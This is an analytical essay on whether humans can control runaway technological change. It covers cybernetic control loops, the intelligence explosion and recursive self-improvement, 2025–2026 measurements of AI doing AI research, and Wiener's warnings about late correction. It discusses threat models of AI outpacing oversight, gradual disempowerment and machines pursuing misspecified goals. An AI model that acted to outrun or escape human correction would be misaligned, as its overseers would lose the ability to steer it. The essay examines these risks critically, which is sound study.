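# Can People Stay in Control of Runaway Technological Change? Loss of Control and Human-Machine Integration

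## What controlling technological change means

Controlling technological change means noticing when a technology, or technology as a whole, is moving away from what people want, and acting in time to bring it back. Writers have long disagreed about whether people can do this. Some argue that technological change feeds on itself, grows faster than anyone can correct it and so escapes human direction. Others argue that people can keep directing it, either by joining themselves more closely to their machines or by adapting laws and institutions. According to the essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, writers have expressed a fear of out-of-control technology for at least several centuries, and they do not agree on what control would be.

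Much of the exact vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s.

### The control loop

*Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) defines control as keeping to a goal by actively compensating for whatever disturbs it. The usual example is a thermostat. Suppose the goal is to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C. A sensor measures the temperature, and a switch compares the reading with that range and turns on a boiler when the room is too cold. The boiler warms the room, the sensor takes a new reading, and the sequence repeats. Living things have such goals too. Human body temperature, for example, must stay between roughly 35 and 40°C, according to Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics.

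Every step takes time, and the response delay is the time from the start of a problem to the moment a correction takes effect. The delay matters more when the problem grows faster. If the office loses one degree every ten minutes, a fifteen-minute delay lets the temperature fall by a degree and a half, which is within the range. A half-hour delay lets it fall by three degrees, which is outside the range, even though the thermostat and boiler are the same. Donella Meadows, a systems analyst, included the length of delays relative to the rate of change in her list of twelve places to intervene in a system. Delays are often hard to shorten, and *Leverage Points*, a summary of her list, quotes her advice that slowing the system down achieves more than wishing the delays away.

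### Feedback and runaway

A thermostat works by negative feedback, a response that reduces a departure from a goal. The word "negative" implies no judgement. In *How can we think the complex?*, Gershenson and Heylighen give another example of negative feedback, an organisation with an entrenched culture whose members resist, ignore or deflect every attempt at reform. Positive feedback is a response that enlarges the change that set it off. A firm that reinvests its earnings can produce more, earn more and reinvest again, so its output grows exponentially. Principia Cybernetica Web lists industrial expansion as positive feedback, along with compound interest and the spread of cancer cells.

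Delay does more damage when the departure from a target keeps doubling. If a room cools at a steady rate, waiting twice as long to correct it doubles the departure from the target temperature. But a departure that doubles every year is four times its original size after two years and sixteen times after four.

Runaway is growth by positive feedback that existing correction does not contain. On a stock exchange, speculation is positive feedback, since a rising price leads buyers to expect a still higher one. Supply and demand provide negative feedback, because a higher price puts buyers off. Prices swing unpredictably between the two. Principia Cybernetica Web holds that a positive loop left to itself can only destroy the system it belongs to, but few loops in an economy run unopposed. Showing that technological growth reinforces itself is therefore not enough to establish runaway without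 also measuring the strength and speed of the opposing loops. Meadows ranks weakening a positive loop as more effective than strengthening the negative loops against it.

### Setting goals as well as reaching them

Someone outside a thermostat sets its goal, but nobody does this for an industry or a society, so an account of control at that scale has to include where goals come from. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writing about losing control of artificial intelligence never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. They call whoever sets the goal an "entity" and the means of reaching it a "system". The two can overlap. In the Apollo programme, the United States government set the goal of a moon landing and was also part of the system,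 of up to 400,000 workers, that achieved it.

On this account, an entity in control meets four conditions. It can set goals and replace those that fail. Its loop of sensing, deciding and intervening works. It has enough different responses for the disturbances it meets, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of its parts fit the goals of the whole. An entity loses some control when any of these conditions fails. Such losses happen every day, as when people miss trains or governments lose elections. Chin and colleagues ask whether the failure dies away or spreads. For example, a truck driver who skids on a wet road may recover and arrive a little late, or may crash and die.

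Chin and colleagues' definition lets whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so a society that scaled back its goals to fit whatever its technology delivered might count as being in control. They try to prevent this by treating it as a failure when lower goals drift away from higher ones, but this doesn't work if the higher goals drift too. They take that possibility seriously, citing a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. One experiment on one network is weak evidence about humanity's highest goals, but it does show a machine changing the preferences of the people who are supposed to direct it.

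### One machine, one industry, the whole course of change

A refrigerator has a thermostat, and its owner chooses the setting. For decades refrigerators also used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that thin the ozone layer. A refrigerator could hold its temperature perfectly while the industry that built it damaged the atmosphere, because no refrigerator had an ozone sensor. Other people corrected the problem through a separate control loop. Researchers detected the thinning, states agreed to ban CFCs, and the ozone layer began to recover gradually. Chin and colleagues present this as a working control loop at the scale of humanity. That seems fair, though humanity brought only one family of chemicals under control, and the ban did not settle which technologies would come next.

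The controller, meaning whoever or whatever notices and acts, changes with the scale. For one machine it may be a user, or an engineer who finished work on it years earlier. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel injector pumps, which operate too quickly for any person to supervise, so designers must fix the limits in advance. In an industry, firms, customers and regulators each control part of the loop and want different things from it. For technological change as a whole, Chin and colleagues find no seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed loop; humanity's goals emerge from markets, culture and institutions. Anyone who claims that people control technological change should therefore be able to say who senses, decides and acts. Claiming that people have lost control requires saying who had it before, and some critics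 reply that nobody ever did.

Controlling each part of a system does not guarantee control of the whole. Chin and colleagues recall two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing systems reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Each system followed its owner's rule, but together they made a sale impossible. People can also control the whole without controlling every part. A delivery company that loses one truck can send another, and a shepherd can move a flock without commanding each sheep. We can therefore conclude rather little about technology in general from whether single machines behave well or badly.

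Even for one machine, it can be hard to say who the controller is. In *The purpose of cybernetics*, Ranulph Glanville argues that a thermostat's switch controls the boiler but the boiler also controls the switch, so control is circular. This is a minor problem for a thermostat, because a person outside the circle still picks the temperature. It is more serious for a society, where companies lobby the governments that regulate them and machines help shape what their users want. The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. If the line and the inspector are treated as one system, the inspector is part of its control, but if they are treated as two, the inspector provides oversight, which detects and repairs failures after the fact.

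### Prediction, influence and good outcomes

People can control things they cannot predict. Gershenson and Heylighen observe that a central bank can slow an overheated economy by raising interest rates, without knowing which social, political or technical causes overheated it. For this to work, the bank must react before the problem has grown, have enough responses available and know which one fits. Manheim and Homewood seem to ask for more when they apply the rule from control theory that a controller needs a known system and sufficient feedback. The two views are compatible if a controller must know what its own actions will do but not what caused the disturbance, as when the bank knows the effect of higher rates but not why the economy is overheating. The example is weaker than it looks, however, because the Federal Reserve's adjustments of the interest rate have not made business cycles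 go away, as Meadows remarks in Nonprofit Quarterly's *places to intervene in a system*.

Influence is weaker than control. A driver who brakes hard when the rear wheels start to slide strongly influences the car but makes the skid worse. Some theorists think people can influence a society but not control it. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss at length, argue that an outsider can only "perturb" a political system, because the system responds according to its own internal logic. Chin and colleagues answer that someone who shapes conditions so that a system reliably moves towards a goal is in control, however indirectly. Because the effect must be reliable, a policy that happens to work once doesn't count as control, but a ban that removes a chemical from use wherever states enforce it does.

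A good outcome can also happen without control. The sun rises every day, but nobody controls it, which is why Chin and colleagues exclude goals that are a "foregone conclusion". They also exclude luck, because the winner of a lottery did not control the draw. So even if technology has made people richer and healthier, that does not show whether anyone controlled its course.

Harm does not prove that control has failed. A truck driver who steals his cargo does harm, but he is in control of the theft. Control can also fail without harming anyone, as when a thermostat breaks in mild weather. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* contrasts Wiener's view with that of scholars who study the social shaping of technology. These scholars worry mostly about cases like the theft, in which a technology does what its makers intended and harms other people.

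### Three ways to lose control

Control can fail when a process changes too fast for the controller, who knows what to do and has the means to do it, to act in time. The extreme case in Chin and colleagues' paper is a heating system that measures the temperature once a year. They see a milder case in the regulation of AI, which has lagged behind the technology.

A controller can also lack adequate responses, however early it starts. A boiler that is too small won't keep a house warm in a blizzard, even if it runs from the start. Large numbers can also overwhelm a controller. An air defence that can shoot down any one missile may be helpless against a thousand at once. Chin and colleagues see a similar problem in courts, where fake evidence takes few resources to generate with AI and many to check.

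People may also hand the decisions over. The loop may then run fast and with ample resources, but towards results that nobody is examining. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler with a "Tank Day" promotion, under a slogan that the public widely read as mocking the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues report that, according to the company, a generative AI tool had produced the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, but some signed without opening the attachments, and a member of staff added the slogan later without sending it for approval. Manheim and Homewood warn more generally that a person whose job is to approve what the machine has already decided provides only a "veneer" of oversight.

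People can delegate a decision and stay in control of it, as long as they can still judge the result and take the decision back. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. The company had lost some control of service quality, but it could still notice the problem and reverse course.

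The remedy depends on the kind of loss of control. Slowing the technology down helps a regulator who is merely late. It helps a regulator who has no adequate response only if they use the extra time to develop one, and it doesn't help officials who have stopped exercising their judgement. These losses can also reinforce each other. Chin and colleagues describe a loop in which algorithms shorten the time available for decisions, so people who want to keep up rely on more algorithms, which shorten it further.

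### The main positions

The cybernetic warning, which goes back to Wiener, is that machines may carry out badly chosen instructions before people can correct them. In this view, people still choose the goals. The autonomous technology thesis goes further and claims that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people choose. Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner wrote the best-known treatments of this thesis.

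Gradual disempowerment, a term from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), is the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend on machines instead of people. It can happen without a sudden takeover, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it.

Supporters of human-machine integration want to keep people in the loop by making them more capable. They use "integration" to mean any lasting arrangement in which people and machines think or act as parts of one system, from shared software to brain implants. Advocates of institutional steering favor laws, agreements, funding, standards and professional rules, which let people change how fast or in what direction a technology develops without having to keep pace with machines. The ban on CFCs is an example of this approach.

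## How technological change speeds itself up

Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later they used existing computers to design new ones and to work out many of the details. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gives this example in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* to show how technology builds on itself. Better tools make research more productive, which leads to even better tools.

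This positive feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology in human history could be said to contribute to its own improvement. A blacksmith can use a hammer to make a better hammer, yet hammers have not improved explosively. For change to keep speeding up, each round of improvement must be proportionally larger than the last or come sooner. Writers who predict runaway growth have offered several reasons to expect this.

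### The intelligence explosion

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), another British mathematician, I. J. Good, described how this might happen. He supposed that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate the baby Newton machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "explosive" scientific progress to follow, and guessed that it would happen in 1978.

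In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the argument that technological change speeds itself up. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

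The argument leaves out how hard each new design is. If a machine is ten times better at design than its makers, but improving on it is twenty times harder than building it was, the next machine will take longer to develop than the first. In 1962, Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably didn't. Cunningham and colleagues object to his later claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, arguing that diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input could prevent it.

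In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge noted that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads first. He reasoned that machines able to do this much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He predicted runaway change "beyond any hope of control" and called it the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the world stop being useful. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

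Vinge's comparison works best for problems that thinking alone can solve. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however fast the researchers think. Vinge said that if he was wrong, he would expect computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. A simple equation shows how much depends on whether design tools improve faster than design problems get harder.

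### Three kinds of growth

Let A be the level of a technology, such as the speed of a computer that costs $1,000. Suppose that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = cA^p

Here c sets the pace, and p measures how strongly the existing level of technology feeds back into further improvement. Existing technology helps researchers, which raises p, but earlier researchers have already made the easier discoveries, which lowers it. If these two effects cancel out, p is 0 and the technology improves by the same amount every year.

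The percentage growth rate is cA^(p−1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1. In the table, A starts at 1 and c is 0.05 a year, so growth begins at 5% a year in every case.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 39 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
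| 40 | 4 | 7.39 | diverges |

With p at 0.5, the technology improves by a larger amount each year, but its growth rate halves to 2.5% by year 40. With p at 1, growth is exponential, as with compound interest. With p at 1.5, A reaches 160,000 about five weeks before the end of year 40 and grows without limit as the year ends.

No computer can be infinitely fast, so something the model treats as constant must change by year 40 at the latest, and the model then stops applying. For example, the researchers may run out of chips, or p may fall as the remaining problems get harder. The earlier part of the curve could still be right. A sixteenfold improvement in thirty years is quite possible, and it may be enough to cause serious trouble.

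The first ten years look much the same in all three columns, so someone with a decade of slightly inaccurate measurements could not tell which kind of growth they were seeing.

### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil (2001) set out his own mathematical model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He assumed that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give the equation above with p equal to 1. Growth is exponential because he assumed that a given amount of computing power always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know.

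Kurzweil's data showed faster growth. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. To explain this, he added a second loop, in which a more cost-effective technology attracts more spending. If spending grows exponentially, then c does too, and the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The formula he prints, however, has the square of time in the exponent, which gives slower growth than a double exponential. In this model p is still 1. The extra acceleration comes from increased spending, so it lasts only as long as spending keeps growing.

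Kurzweil points out that the growth rates he describes stay finite. He uses "Singularity" to mean a period when change is so fast that it looks infinite to people living through it.

Kurzweil knew that no single technology grows exponentially for ever. Each follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off. In his account, the levelling off encourages people to invest in a replacement. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then transistors already had a market in portable radios. He counted five such technologies in computing and expected more to follow.

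Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers all of technology, but his best evidence for it is the data on computing speed per dollar. He claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He based this on the shrinking intervals between major breakthroughs, from stone tools to the World Wide Web. Those intervals are much less convincing than the computing data, because somebody has to choose which breakthroughs count, and people tend to remember more of the recent ones.

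Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argues against the Singularity on the grounds that growth that looks exponential, including that of technological change as a whole, is usually the early part of an S-curve. But the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so fitting curves to past growth can't settle whether Modis or Kurzweil is right. In 2005 another physicist, Jonathan Huebner, counted important innovations per head of world population and concluded that the rate had peaked in the nineteenth century. However, a rate per head can fall while the total rises, and historians may take decades to recognise that an innovation was important.

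### Ideas get harder to find

Better evidence comes from comparing research effort with results. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that research effort had risen while its productivity had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

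Cunningham and colleagues say this work implies that p is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Chips still improved exponentially because firms kept hiring. If p is 0.5 and progress is proportional to research effort, a technology can keep growing at 5% a year as long as effort grows at 2.5% a year, and so doubles roughly every 28 years. Progress can even accelerate while each step gets harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that this can happen because more people can work in parallel, and because writing, printing and digital networks save them from repeating each other's work.

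Bloom and colleagues studied research by people, whose numbers grow slowly and don't depend much on how good the latest chip is. Good and Vinge were writing about machines that do the research. If AI can do this, each improvement in AI also adds research effort, which creates a second loop alongside the first. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of the two loops. If p is 0.5 for the technology alone, the loop through AI researchers has to contribute more than another 0.5 before growth accelerates by itself. We can use the evidence that ideas get harder to find to estimate how strong the second loop has to be, but not to measure its actual strength.

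### Shortages that could stop the loop

AI research needs computing power as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments and other training that never reached a public product. If AI systems propose a hundred times as many ideas but the number of chips stays the same, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested. How much this shortage matters depends on whether better thinking can replace some of the experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025, but their results were inconclusive.

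A process also speeds up only as much as its slowest part allows. Suppose a job has two stages of an hour each, and AI cuts one of them to a minute. The whole job then takes 61 minutes instead of 120, so it is slightly less than twice as fast. Some improvements have a natural limit too. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI starts to help with whatever is holding it back.

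Better algorithms may also depend on bigger computers. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If that pattern is built into the technology, algorithms will help less and less once computing power stops growing. But the pattern may exist only because researchers expected to have big computers and looked for algorithms suited to them.

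The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Revenue creates a feedback loop, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips. But chips need electricity and data centres, which local residents can oppose. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Most of the leading laboratories' spending also depends on investors who expect future profits, and those investors can lose patience.

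### Measuring AI progress in 2025 and 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its figures for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. By May its tests had become too easy. METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

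The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, also shows a speed-up, but an earlier one. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Its September 2026 figures give 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress on this index has been fast and steady for two years, with no sign of further acceleration.

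Neither measure shows what caused the speed-up in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the computing power used for training has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025. With inputs growing this quickly, AI could improve very fast even if AI did none of the research.

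AI laboratories publish figures on how much of their research AI now does. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude models write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its coding tool, and code output per person has risen eightfold. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that in this comparison, models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

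OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. According to a company chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. These figures show that OpenAI's researchers find the agents worth paying for but, like a count of lines of code, they don't measure how much faster the research goes.

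METR tested AI's contribution more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes the results. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that each 1% gain had taken a person about 16 hours. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The contest was a hard test for the agents because people had already found most of the easy improvements.

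### Does the AI loop sustain itself?

Many writers call AI's contribution to its own development "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about how much AI must contribute for the term to apply. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out, a growing role for AI in research does not by itself show that the process is sustained. For that, the improvements from each cycle have to add to the capacity for the next.

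Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would speed up even if nobody added more people or chips. They multiply three quantities and check whether the product is greater than 1.

The first quantity is the return on research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the inputs to research have also roughly tripled, so they set it at 1. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They put this at 6.5, meaning a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch index. The product of the three exceeds 1 if the second is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

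Nobody has measured the second quantity properly, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching 15% would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

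Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and writing code is only part of research. This makes the case for a self-sustaining loop even weaker. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point has been growing.

The threshold is also uncertain. The authors assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they list estimates as high as tenfold. Using the tenfold figure and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The paper therefore makes it little more than plausible that the loop could not yet sustain itself in mid-2026. Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026), and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

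Even a self-sustaining loop might not spread far. AI could get much better at the things that improve AI, such as writing code and tuning algorithms, without getting much better at running a hospital. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs faster, but most work has no such test. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

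### From fast growth to loss of control

Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, the growth equation can't show that people will lose control, because it doesn't include their efforts to keep it. Money in a savings account, for example, grows exponentially, but its owner can withdraw it at any time.

Good was confident that an intelligence explosion would happen but left its outcome open. In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he wrote that it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In 1965 he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

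Vinge's conclusion that control was hopeless depends on a claim about politics as well as his claims about speed. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that governments could not stop it even if they all feared it. He also argued that a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. This political claim could be false even if everything he wrote about speed is true.

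Kurzweil also expected technology to "get out of our control", because people would no longer think fast enough to follow it. But he meant people as they are now, and he expected them to become faster by merging with their machines. Whether or not that is realistic, he was comparing the speed of the technology with the speed of the people trying to direct it. Cunningham and colleagues make the same comparison when they warn that a sudden acceleration would leave less time to put safeguards in place. But the same technology might help people find and fix problems sooner.

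Slow growth doesn't guarantee control either. In the slowest column of the table, the growth rate halves over forty years, but the technology still becomes four times as powerful, so a government that needs fifty years to change its laws would be too late.

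## When correction comes too late

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people could lose control of a machine even if they were able to switch it off, because they might not understand what it was doing until long after it had finished. Any criticism of its work would then come too late to matter. He was answering the common view that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in, so people can always interfere and change its instructions.

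### Wiener's argument

Wiener described human action as "a feedback action", which requires information as well as strength. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't feel the position of his own limbs, so he falls over. In the same way, the operator of a machine may have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it.

Wiener's most practical example is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The factory may bankrupt him by making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory works as programmed, and he could have stopped it on any day of those six months.

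Wiener also pointed to an IBM program that learned to play checkers. It studied the record of earlier games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces on each side. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had fully effective control of it. That seems too strong, since the programmer could have ended any game between two moves. But the program shows that designers may not foresee what a learning machine will do. They then have to watch it as it runs, which is hard if it acts much faster than they can.

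Speed alone doesn't cause a disaster. If the owner of the bottle factory had told it to make only as many bottles as customers ordered, he could have ignored it for a year. When people can no longer correct a machine, the outcome depends on the instructions they gave it at the start. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

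He was most worried about machines that might decide when to launch a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because humanity would not survive enough real nuclear wars to train them. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might follow a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

Wiener thought that any large difference in speed causes trouble, whichever side is faster. Science develops so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in one person's life, and a scientist sees only a small part of what his work leads to. A harm that takes a century to appear can therefore go uncorrected too.

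### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer chose.

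Even if all of this is true, the owner of the bottle factory would still go bankrupt, because the factory carries out his intention exactly and he finds out too late that it was a bad one. Samuel's reply works better against another part of Wiener's article, which compares intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up dominating their Roman masters. The argument about time holds even if machines have no will, as long as a programmer can't work out everything that follows from his own rules. Samuel couldn't do so himself, or his program could not have beaten him. Chin and colleagues likewise conclude that people can lose some control to AI that is far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time.

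Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers. By then he thought computers were a million times faster than the brain, but he still called Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. Samuel's judgment is some evidence against Wiener, though in 1981 most computers still passed their results to people, who decided what to do with them.

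The same comments contain a better reply to the argument about time, although Samuel did not present it as one. He noted that automatic factories had been slow to arrive because engineers had underestimated how hard it is to connect a computer to the physical world, for example by giving it vision. A factory run by a computer that thinks a million times faster than a person does not make bottles a million times faster. This reply is much weaker for computer networks and financial markets, where almost nothing but information has to move.

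### Friction

Heylighen (2002), in *Complexity and Information Overload in Society*, argues that greater efficiency makes society harder to control because it removes friction, the physical obstacles that once slowed down accidents as well as useful work. A hard billiard ball passes on nearly all the energy of a blow, while a ball of soft clay absorbs it. If each step in a chain passes on half of what it receives, only about a thousandth is left after ten steps, but if each passes on 95%, about 60% is left.

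Pests, rot and slow transport used to destroy much of the harvest before it reached the table. Modern farms and distributors have removed most of these losses, but they can also deliver a poison more efficiently. In Belgium, oil contaminated with dioxins got into animal feed and then into chickens, and shops across the country sold the meat and eggs before anyone discovered the problem.

Friction also caused disasters. Heylighen notes that where farming is inefficient, a bad year can leave people with almost nothing to eat. The networks that spread a contaminated product can also spread the order to recall it. His argument therefore depends on people's responses having sped up less than the problems they need to correct.

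*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but people still think, learn and talk at about the same pace, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. The paper compares the asymmetry to living through all the technological change between 1925 and 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, roughly a tenth of normal waking time.

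Heylighen argues that people don't keep up because of information overload, which means receiving more information than one can process. He cites research showing that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and an estimate that the brain consciously processes at most 126 bits per second. Cheap publishing makes the overload worse by adding what he calls "data smog", a mass of irrelevant or false material. People can't read everything, and they can't tell whether they have missed anything important without reading the rest.

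He also cites a 1996 survey in which two-thirds of managers suffered increased tension, and a third ill health, because of information overload. That is evidence of stress, but it doesn't show that they made decisions later or worse. A simple calculation shows the danger better. If a control room receives 120 alarms an hour and its staff can examine 100, then after ten hours 200 alarms are waiting, and a new one waits two hours for attention. The delay keeps growing even though the staff are working at the same speed.

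Organisations that are slow to correct a technology are also slow to adopt it, so some friction remains. Heylighen reports that electric power took about twenty years to raise productivity significantly, because organisations needed time to learn to use it.

### The computer virus

Heylighen's clearest example is a computer virus that spreads from each infected computer to one more every day. One infected computer becomes two after a day, about a thousand after ten days and about a million after twenty. He suggests that people are likely to step in at around a thousand infections, when they have enough cases to diagnose the problem. By a million, large parts of the network may have shut down and be unable to respond. People would have the ten days between those two points to organise a response, which he considers short but reasonable.

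A faster network leaves less time.

| Speed of the network | 1,000 infections | 1 million infections | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Day 10 | Day 20 | 10 days |
| Twice as fast | Day 5 | Day 10 | 5 days |
| Ten times as fast | Day 1 | Day 2 | 1 day |

Earlier detection gains little time when a virus spreads quickly. If somebody notices the virus when it has infected about 30 computers instead of 1,000, they catch it five doublings earlier. That is five days on the original network but only twelve hours on the fastest one.

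The example leaves out several things that help the defenders. A real virus runs out of vulnerable computers, so its growth slows and follows an S-curve. Heylighen also assumes that people need the same ten days however fast the network is, but a faster network would deliver a finished repair sooner. And a security program can block a suspicious file before anyone diagnoses it. The example fits best when the threat is new and nobody has prepared for it.

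### How much delay is too much

A standard result in control theory gives a limit on delay. Let x be the distance from a target, and suppose that it grows at a rate g if nobody does anything. A controller pushes back in proportion to x, but because of the delay T, the push depends on what x was some time ago:

dx/dt = g·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

Here k is the strength of the correction. Without a delay, any k greater than g brings x back to zero. With a delay, a k that is too large also fails, because the controller is responding to an earlier departure that has since shrunk. It overshoots the target, corrects in the other direction and overshoots by more.

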